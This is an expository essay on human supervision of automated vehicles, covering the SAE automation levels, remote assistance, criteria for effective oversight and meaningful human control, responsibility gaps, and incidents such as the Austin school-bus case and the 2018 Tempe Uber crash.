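# Human supervision of automated vehicles: which kinds are worth building in and recognising in law

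## What human supervision of an automated vehicle is, and how much time it has

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do part or all of the driving. Human supervision of it is any arrangement by which a person can watch, direct, correct, stop or judge that driving. This includes supervision by a driver behind the wheel, a worker at a screen in another state, a police officer standing in the road and an official who grants permits.

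SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies most of the field's vocabulary, gives the example of a driver in stop-and-go traffic whose car is steering and controlling its own speed. When a faulty brake caliper makes the car pull slightly to the left under braking, the driver notices and either corrects the steering or switches the automation off.

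On 12 January 2026 an empty robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car belonged to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. Its software prompted a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. There was no crash. These findings are preliminary and come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

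On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto, in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), reports that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to the freeways. The department restricted Waymo's permit but did not suspend it, so the cars could still work on other streets.

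The driver had a moment to change the path of one car. The remote worker had one decision to make and could take as long as the bus was stopped. The DMV's officials acted too late to affect the incidents that prompted their order, but the order covered every later freeway trip in the state.

### The driving task and the SAE levels

SAE International defines the driving task as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes choosing a destination or departure time. Driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human driver keeps watching the road. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task without anyone having to watch.

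Nearly every such system works only within certain operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day its makers designed it for (the "operational design domain" in standards). When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle needs to reach a safe stop, meaning a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash (the "minimal risk condition" in standards). This can mean parking on the shoulder, or stopping in the lane if too much has failed for the vehicle to do anything better.

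SAE sorts automation into six levels according to who does which part of this work.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Dealing with failure | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
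| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE calls Level 1 "driver assistance", but people commonly use the term for Level 2 as well, where the car controls both steering and speed and the driver only has to watch. At Level 3 the system also does the watching, but it cannot always bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. A person must therefore be ready to respond to a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without human help.

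An automation level describes the role that the designers expect a person to play, whether or not the person plays it. Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the user who must be ready to take over. A Level 4 prototype also stays at Level 4 when a test driver watches the road and intervenes, because the level depends on the design intent.

Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, dispute that last rule. They argue that if safe operation depends on a backup driver, the vehicle is at most Level 3 in practice, with the problems that handovers bring. Their wider complaint is that the levels encourage people to believe that automation grows in a straight line, that it directly replaces human work, and that more of it is better. The levels also leave little room for people and machines working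 together, and they reduce the vehicle's surroundings to an unspecified set of operating conditions. Waymo's vans on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on dedicated infrastructure at Heathrow airport were both called Level 4, though they had little in common.

SAE had responded to this criticism before it was published. Since 2018 the standard has described the levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers are labels. They "do not specify or imply hierarchy in terms of relative merit", nor any order of technical sophistication or deployment. Stayton and Stilgoe knew of the disclaimer and thought it too weak to change how people read a numbered list. They have a point, and SAE's own text supports them. SAE lists, among its changes to an earlier German scheme, distinctions that allow a "step-wise progression through the levels".

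The criticism that the levels hide human work is harder to settle. SAE International defines remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers, and *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report, describes how the standard's scope grew to recognise human roles. But remote assistants have no column in the summary of levels. Waymo classes the Austin car as Level 4, for which the summary assigns all the work of driving to the "system", yet a worker in Michigan decided whether the car moved. Such help is not exceptional. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers and practitioners agree that current systems cannot handle every situation that a driver in the car can, and that they look to remote workers to make up the difference. The trade publication School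 Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use these workers. The levels are useful for stating what the designers expect of the person in the vehicle, but they are a poor guide to how many people a driverless service needs or what those people do.

### Supervising a computer that drives

Supervisory control, an older idea from control engineering, fits the remote worker better. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, used the term for arrangements in which people instruct a computer from time to time and receive information from it continually, while the computer runs the fast loop of sensing and acting. In one version, the computer keeps working on its own, and a person occasionally checks and adjusts it. In another, the computer carries out an instruction, reports the result and waits for the next instruction.

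A slow communications link does not disrupt a control loop that runs entirely inside the vehicle. The delay only limits how often a person can give instructions and check how they are carried out. A remote worker can therefore send a stopped car a new path around roadworks, and a second's delay matters very little. In remote driving, a person steers or brakes from a distance in real time, so the delay is inside the loop. With driver assistance, the computer runs the steering loop, but the driver has to be ready to take over at any instant, and so supervises at the pace of manual driving while doing little of the driving.

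How fast a supervisor must be depends on the kind of decision. SAE International adopts a division that J. A. Michon published in 1985:

- Operational decisions are split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration, such as holding a lane or avoiding a sudden obstacle.
- Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres in traffic: whether to overtake, when to change lanes, what speed suits the road.
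- Strategic decisions settle whether, when and where to travel, and by which route.

The driving task includes operational and tactical decisions but not strategic ones. The Austin prompt concerned a tactical decision, whether to wait or go. California's freeway order is closer to a strategic decision because it determines where the cars may travel. Only someone already watching with a hand near the controls can make operational decisions.

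### How much time each supervisor has

Supervision also differs in whether it comes before, during or after the driving. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studies university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students, and sets out a distinction by Baum and Laux that also applies to vehicles. In anticipatory oversight, people limit what a system may do before it runs or between runs. In synchronous oversight, they watch it in real time and can step in at once. In asynchronous oversight, they review its logs or audit it afterwards.

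| Time available | Who supervises | What that person can still change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a second to a few seconds | Driver using driver assistance; remote driver | The vehicle's path and speed | During |
| About ten seconds | Person in the driving seat after a takeover request | Whether the trip continues under manual driving or ends in a safe stop | During |
| Tens of seconds to minutes | Remote assistant; police or rescue crew; passenger who wants to stop | The next manoeuvre of a vehicle that has stopped or can afford to wait | During |
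| A trip or an incident | Passenger; dispatcher; fleet operator; local emergency officials | Destination, route, which areas are closed, what happens after a crash | Before and during |
| Months to years | Regulators; investigators; engineers; courts | Software, permits, operating conditions and liability, for later trips | Before and after |

The boundaries are approximate. SAE International says a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a takeover request but gives no upper limit, so ten seconds is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

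California has set time limits for the third row. Rules that the state adopted on 28 April 2026 require companies to respond to a first responder's call within 30 seconds, and to direct their fleets to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an official's electronic message (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). At 30 miles an hour, a car covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds. The limits will help when a robotaxi is blocking a fire crew's way, but they are too long to stop a robotaxi that is about to hit a firefighter.

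A collision in Santa Monica, California, illustrates that limit. A Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but struck a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. A remote worker helped only after the impact, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Regulators can move faster than the bottom row suggests. The construction-zone incident happened on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), and the restriction took effect six days later. Finding out whether a fault has gone takes months. Waymo paused freeway driving in May 2026 after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction, and was only starting to return in late July, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). By November its cars were making the same kind of error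 again.

The school-bus problem followed a similar course. The federal vehicle-safety regulator opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025, and on 10 December Waymo notified it of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The Austin car passed the bus a month later, this time because a person had given it a wrong answer.

The freeway order also connects the slowest kind of supervision, official review after incidents, with the fastest, a person in the car. After reviewing incidents, California officials withdrew permission for further driverless trips on freeways. Waymo responded by stopping freeway rides in all its markets, including those outside California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Paoletto reports that the company still plans to test on freeways with a trained specialist on board.

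### What supervision is for

People want supervision for at least seven reasons, and a role that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

Human supervision can aim to prevent harm, which is why a driver watches the road, or to get a stuck vehicle moving. SAE International's definition of remote assistance uses the second aim, saying that a person provides it "in order to facilitate trip continuation". In Austin the two aims conflicted. The car had stopped for the bus unaided, before any other vehicle did, and the remote worker's answer got it moving again and sent it past the stop arms. Anyone who measured remote assistance by the number of trips it restarts would count that as a success.

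Supervision can also be a way to exercise public authority over a vehicle. Police officers close roads, hold traffic back and wave it through red lights, and a vehicle that ignores them defeats the purpose of their instructions even when nobody is in danger. Passengers have a more private claim to direct the vehicle, because they choose where to go and may want to get out early. SAE International suggests that in vehicles without pedals or a steering wheel, a passenger might pull an emergency lever, and the ADS would then bring the vehicle to a safe stop or halt it in its path.

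Another reason for human supervision is to make someone answerable. California's new rules let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a moving violation. Meaningful human control requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that some person understand it and answer for it. But the burden can easily fall on the wrong person. Faas and colleagues warn of overseers who end up responsible for outcomes they could not effectively influence, which could well happen to a remote worker with a poor view of the scene.

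Supervision can also help improve the system. A takeover can be useful for this purpose even if the car would have managed without it, because engineers can study what led up to it. California publishes a yearly report on test driving that includes the occasions when a safety driver took control. The report for the year to November 2025, in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), covers more than 9 million miles.

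The remaining reason for human supervision is to protect jobs or public confidence. A rule that every driverless lorry must carry an attendant would preserve paid work and make some people feel safer, whether or not the attendant could prevent a crash. A legislature may reasonably hold these political aims, but they need their own justification, because achieving them doesn't show that the lorry is safer. Such confidence is also easy to lose. Faas and colleagues note that oversight that fails can undermine trust in the system it was meant to safeguard.

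## What separates effective supervision from supervision in name only

A company can put a person in the driving seat or at a remote screen without making its cars any safer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

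### Four conditions for making a difference

Causal power means the person can change the outcome. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The remote worker in the Santa Monica case had no power over the collision because they became involved only after the impact.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, the risk and the likely effect of each intervention to choose well. The remote worker in Austin had plenty of power over the car but gave the wrong answer about the school bus. If a poor camera view or a confusing prompt caused the mistake, that would be a failure of epistemic access, whereas inattention would be a different failure and need a different fix.

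Supervision can fail because the supervisor lacks self-control, which here means the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Drunk or severely sleep-deprived people lack it. Sterz and colleagues also give the example of someone whose job overseeing a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off. Telling the worker to concentrate won't solve the problem if a normal person can't do the job.

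Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce risk while giving proper weight to everyone's interests. If an employer paid remote workers by the number of stopped cars they got moving each hour, a worker might see the bus clearly and still have a reason to clear the prompt quickly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which relates these conditions to job design, accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

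Some measures help with one condition and harm another. Requiring supervisors to explain their decisions can keep them attentive. But if they must file a report whenever they override the system, they may let a decision stand when they suspect it is wrong but can't easily say why. Time pressure can prevent two conditions from being met at once, since a person with only a few seconds may neither understand a warning nor reach the control.

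Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility, and summarise this as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". So a person who could not fairly be held responsible for an outcome was not supervising it effectively. People seem to notice when they are in this position. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

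### Meaningful human control

These four conditions describe one supervisor, whereas meaningful human control is a standard for the whole arrangement of vehicle, people and rules. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) applies both to road traffic.

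A system meets the tracking condition when its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons. Suppose a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking with a safe gap means breaking a traffic rule. The passenger wants to keep moving, the cyclist wants room, and the legislature had reasons for the rule. A car that squeezes past the cyclist to stay within the rule responds to the legislature's reasons but not to the cyclist's. For a Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) asked experts about a case of overtaking a cyclist. They put the safety of vulnerable road users first and treated following the rules as important but conditional.

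A system meets the tracing condition when at least one person involved in its design or use understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for what it does. That person could be the driver, an engineer or a worker in a control centre. A person can have one kind of understanding without the other. Suryana cites evaluations of commercial systems in which drivers often did not know how well they or the car could react, while manufacturers used disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility.

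Effective supervision requires more than a working steering wheel and brakes, which give the driver what Calvert and colleagues call operational control. They cite research in which drivers took from 2 to 26 seconds to take over from automation. A driver at the slow end of that range would respond too late to affect the outcome of an emergency, despite having operational control throughout.

The theory also counts people who never touch the controls. It places human reasons on a scale from "proximal" (near) reasons, which are specific and personal, to "distal" (distant) reasons, which are general and often built into the system in advance.

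| Distance from the manoeuvre | Whose reason | What they want | How it reaches the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Driver | To avoid the cyclist ahead | Steering and braking |
| Near | Passenger | To arrive by six | Choice of destination and route |
| Distant | Vehicle designer | To leave cyclists a wide gap | Software in every car of the model |
| Most distant | Road planner or legislature | To keep fast traffic away from cyclists | Road layout, signs and traffic law |

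A designer who sets the gap that cars leave when overtaking cyclists decides how thousands of cars will pass them. A passenger in one of those cars may only be able to ask it to stop. The designer therefore has more control over the overtaking manoeuvre than the passenger, despite being nowhere near the road. By the same reasoning, a vehicle with nobody watching it can be under meaningful human control, as long as it responds to the right reasons and someone with the right understanding is accountable for it.

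A theory with so many controllers may leave nobody in particular to answer for a crash. The tracing condition is supposed to prevent this by requiring that at least one such person exist, but it has no rule for dividing responsibility when several people qualify.

### Responsibility gaps and the person who fills them

A responsibility gap is a situation in which an automated system causes harm and it is unclear which person should answer for it. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, because their makers may be unable to predict what they will do. Calvert and colleagues adopt a later division into four kinds:

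- In a culpability gap, nobody can legitimately take the blame for the harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to each other why they and the system acted as they did.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation of a public agency's decision.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use the system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to meet their obligations.

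Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the operator in a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error in their early headlines. The operators did make the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. Managers had also tolerated a recurring fault in the filters for weeks.

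The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation returned primary control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air then became so steep that the computer classed the readings as invalid and turned off the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft.

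In both cases the operators had causal power, but the design had damaged their epistemic access. The cases are evidence that badly designed supervision fails, but weak evidence of how often supervision fails overall, because Elish chose accidents and did not count the occasions when an operator prevented one. Elish also says that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer. But some of the problems Elish describes are harder to blame on bad design. Pilots' skills fade and their awareness generally drops as automation takes over more of the work, so even a pilot with a good display may be out of practice.

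When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s, blame went to the manufacturer rather than the operators. Elish points out that the accidents came to light only after months of investigation, and that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. If this is why the technicians escaped blame, a supervisor with a little information and a button is more exposed to blame than one with neither. A remote worker who answers a single question about a school bus is in that position, as was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

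Evidence from outside these cases supports the same conclusion. Suryana cites several studies in which people held drivers of partly automated cars disproportionately accountable for collisions, even when the system's limits had left the drivers little chance to respond.

### When a supervisor makes a bad system acceptable

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines the effects of promising a supervisor before any accident happens, whereas Elish is concerned with what happens to the supervisor afterwards. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

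The first problem is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. In one study, London police officers judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges do override risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. There are exceptions. Green cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

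The second claim follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives a false sense of security and lets agencies adopt flawed tools and leave front-line staff to answer for the results. Green's example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. He argues that if the court would not have allowed the score without human oversight, it had very little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

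The error rates probably don't carry over to vehicles, because a judge is predicting what a stranger will do months from now, whereas a remote worker is looking at whether a bus has its stop arms out. But researchers have found in many fields that people tend to defer to automation. The argument about false security also applies almost unchanged. Driver assistance is acceptable only if drivers actually watch the road, so anyone who approves such a system because a driver is present should provide some evidence that drivers can keep watching.

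Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a decision, so his conclusion is narrower than his title might suggest. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that justification for public review and approval. This is also supervision, but institutions carry it out before the algorithm is in use. Green's evidence therefore counts against assuming that a person overseeing decisions as they are made will catch errors, but it does not rule out any role that has passed a test.

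Sterz and colleagues, who discuss Green's work, consider the research mixed. Operators have caught automated errors in some settings, and design can help. In one method, the machine produces a short set of answers that is very likely to include the right one. If the set has a single answer, the machine proceeds, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people and machines together were more accurate when the person could choose only from that set. The method resembles a remote-assistance prompt, although a person can get even a narrow question wrong, as happened in Austin.

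### Is meaningful human control too vague to design by?

Green found that none of the policies calling for "meaningful" oversight defined it, and he notes that others have made the same complaint about meaningful human control of weapons. Sterz and colleagues say their own account is deliberately vague, because supervising a factory robot takes different amounts of knowledge and power from supervising a university admissions tool. That is reasonable, but they don't say how much is enough in a given context, which is what an engineer or a regulator most needs to know.

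Calvert and colleagues offer vehicle designers and governments a framework for considering how far a system is under meaningful human control, illustrated with three recent cases. According to Suryana, Calvert's earlier evaluations relied mainly on hypothetical scenarios and crash analyses, and found that partly automated cars did not consistently respond to safety considerations. Such evaluations can't show what happens on an ordinary drive, though they can locate a fault after a crash.

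Suryana tried three other approaches. The first was to build tracking into the car by adding a layer of software above the normal driving controller. This layer scores possible paths by how well they fit the reasons of everyone affected, and makes the car plan again when the score falls too low. The scoring gives most weight to vulnerable road users and penalises any solution that ignores someone's reasons. Simulations of a simple overtaking manoeuvre showed that engineers can add this layer without redesigning the controller. But someone still has to choose the weights and the threshold, so the moral disagreement becomes a disagreement about these settings, which other people can at least inspect.

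For the second approach, Suryana analysed 99 of 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which are both driver assistance systems despite the second one's name. For tracking, he used drivers' comments on four safety features to code whether each feature behaved as Tesla described and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. Blind-spot monitoring and lane-keeping did better than emergency braking and collision warnings, which drivers found less consistent. For tracing, he looked at whether drivers stayed alert with their hands on the wheel, were ready to intervene and accepted responsibility.

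Drivers generally accepted that they were responsible but did not always act accordingly. Thirty-nine said they kept both hands on the wheel and 13 said they kept one. Many were less alert with Autopilot on motorways than with Full Self-Driving Beta, which they trusted less. Some put weight on the wheel so that the sensor would register hands. Suryana concluded that the two systems did not fully meet the standard of meaningful human control.

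This conclusion is plausible, but the measures behind it have problems. The interviewers had not designed their questions to study meaningful human control, and the participants were Tesla enthusiasts recruited online who described their own behaviour. Using a feeling of safety as a sign of tracking is risky, because a complacent driver feels safe too. Suryana himself found that drivers could feel safe when the car had not done what they wanted, as long as the situation did not seem dangerous. The test of a driver's "knowledge" came from Tesla's instructions, but keeping both hands on the wheel shows that drivers follow the rules, not that they understand what the car can and can't do.

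The third approach, a driving-simulator experiment co-led by Ashwin George, avoided some of these problems. Twenty-four people, mostly Delft students and researchers aged 23 to 36, steered along a rural road at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour and overtook slower traffic. In every automated run, the car failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist. In half of these runs, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together (haptic shared control). In the other half, a firm push on the wheel switched the automation off for a second (traded control). After each run, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10.

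Shared control scored about one point higher for sufficient control, and somewhat less than a point higher for understanding the car and working with it. Drivers also reacted faster under shared control. Their sense of responsibility did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

The study also tested whether recordings of the driving could stand in for what drivers reported. Of the 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings, only one held up: the more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers who reacted later tended to report more control, the opposite of what one would expect, although this link was too weak to pass the study's threshold for its planned tests. If this link holds up in a larger study, drivers' feeling of control would be a poor guide to how much control they have.

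Suryana concludes from these results that vehicle data can reveal failures of tracking at particular moments, such as a struggle over the wheel, but cannot show on their own whether anyone feels responsible. He does not think the framework is ready for regulators to use, because any pass mark would depend on moral judgements that measurement can't supply. One proposition he defended with the dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". The objection about vagueness is therefore right about certification, since no score yet shows that a vehicle has enough human control. It is weaker against using the idea in design, because Suryana's methods identified faults that an engineer could work on, such as emergency braking that drivers find unpredictable and a hand sensor that a weight can fool.

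## A driver who watches the road while the car drives

A driver using driver assistance has less time to act than almost any other supervisor. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches for mistakes. When the car makes one, the driver has to notice it, decide what to do and act before it causes a crash. Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* explains that the automation need not warn the driver of a problem at all, so there may be no takeover request as there would be at Level 3.

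### How quickly the margin disappears

A driver who sees a lorry stopped ahead in an ordinary car brakes, but a driver supervising an automated car must first work out whether the car is about to brake by itself. Koopman puts the time between a hazard becoming visible and the start of a response at anywhere from a fraction of a second in the best case to tens of seconds when the situation needs thought.

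Suppose a lorry has stopped 100 metres ahead on a dry road, and the car fails to react to it. The table's two-second response time for an alert driver is an assumption. Police measured the table's braking rate of 0.92 g for the Volvo in the 2018 Tempe crash, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Step | Time | Distance at 30 mph | Distance at 70 mph |
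|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the lorry | 0.5 s | 7 m | 16 m |
| Realising that the car isn't braking | 1 s | 13 m | 31 m |
| Deciding to brake and reaching the pedal | 0.5 s | 7 m | 16 m |
| Braking to a stop | 1.5 s at 30 mph, 3.5 s at 70 mph | 10 m | 54 m |
| Total | | 37 m | 117 m |

At 30 miles an hour, the car stops 63 metres short of the lorry. At 70, it hits the lorry at about 39 miles an hour. If the driver didn't spend a second finding out whether the car would brake, it would stop about 14 metres short even at 70.

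Looking away is far more dangerous. If the driver looks down for five seconds just as the lorry comes into view, a car travelling at 70 miles an hour reaches the lorry after 3.2 seconds, before the driver looks up. Even at 30, the car hits the lorry at about 19 miles an hour.

### Why attention falls as the car gets better

Drivers using driver assistance will look down for five seconds, which few would do while steering themselves, because the car usually drives well enough without them. Koopman imagines a car that stops at only half of all stop signs, so its driver will be ready to brake at every one. If the car stops 999 times in a row, hardly any driver will be ready when it runs the thousandth sign. Drivers learn separately about each thing the car does, so they may watch closely at motorway exits, where it performs poorly, and stop watching traffic lights, where it has never failed.

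Drivers tend to pay less attention to a system they have come to trust, which psychologists call automation complacency. It needn't involve laziness, because a driver who has seen 999 correct stops has good evidence that the next one will be correct too. But a system can be reliable enough that its driver stops paying attention and still fail far too often to be left unsupervised.

The NTSB's review of the research cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, though they do better when the task is simple. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simple flight simulation while an automated system managed the engines. The volunteers caught about a third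 of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied.

Something similar happens on real roads. For *Disengagement from Driving when Using Automation During a 4-week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 drivers for a month, ten of whom got a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. Drivers using that feature were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. Ten drivers are too few to show anything about crash rates, but the result suggests that short test drives overstate how attentive drivers will be after weeks of use.

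### The Tempe crash

The most fully documented failure of this kind of supervision involved a test vehicle. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the system to become Level 4, but it still relied on a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and intervene. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

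| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What the test driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle | Was looking down, and had been since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar, a laser sensor, switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looked down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, at first as a stationary one | Looked down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Looked down |
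| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second suppression of braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver took the wheel | Steered left |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was crossing. Its designers also had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's training course prepared its drivers for this.

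Uber added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just to make it less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

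Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road during the first lap. Streaming service records showed that a television programme was playing on her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

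Uber had removed several safeguards that might have helped, including the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's installation switched these off whenever the experimental system was driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

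Uber had also taken the second person out of the car about five months earlier. That person had logged unusual events from the passenger seat, and Uber gave the driver that job and a tablet to do it on. A camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Their few checks between April 2017 and February 2018 still caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Other drivers probably broke it without being caught, since supervisors usually checked after a report of a possible violation.

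The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

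Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges, for negligent homicide. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The defence said that Vasquez had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television programme played on a personal phone on the passenger seat. Vasquez had instead told the NTSB that the personal phone was in a purse and that the tablet had drawn her attention, but the tablet's data contradicted that.

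The defence also argued that once Uber put a driver in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Both points have some force. Complacency doesn't explain why someone starts streaming a television programme just before the car goes onto public roads, and the NTSB called the behaviour deliberate. But Uber knew that its drivers used phones, had a camera that could have caught them, and had designed the car to rely on the driver in an emergency.

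### The case against relying on a watching driver

Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, argue that such crashes are foreseeable and that the fault lies in the role itself. Five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a motorway barrier in California. Tesla said the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention, despite several warnings from the car.

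Canellas and Haga, who have studied how people work with automation in aviation and the military, say this reply ignores nearly 70 years of research. In their view, designers of Level 2 systems automate whatever the technology permits and leave the driver with the rest, which is mostly watching for conditions the automation can't handle. People are bad at doing this for long periods. Drivers lose track of the situation, and in an emergency they suddenly have a lot to do, with skills that have faded from lack of use. They must also judge when to switch off a system whose workings they can't see.

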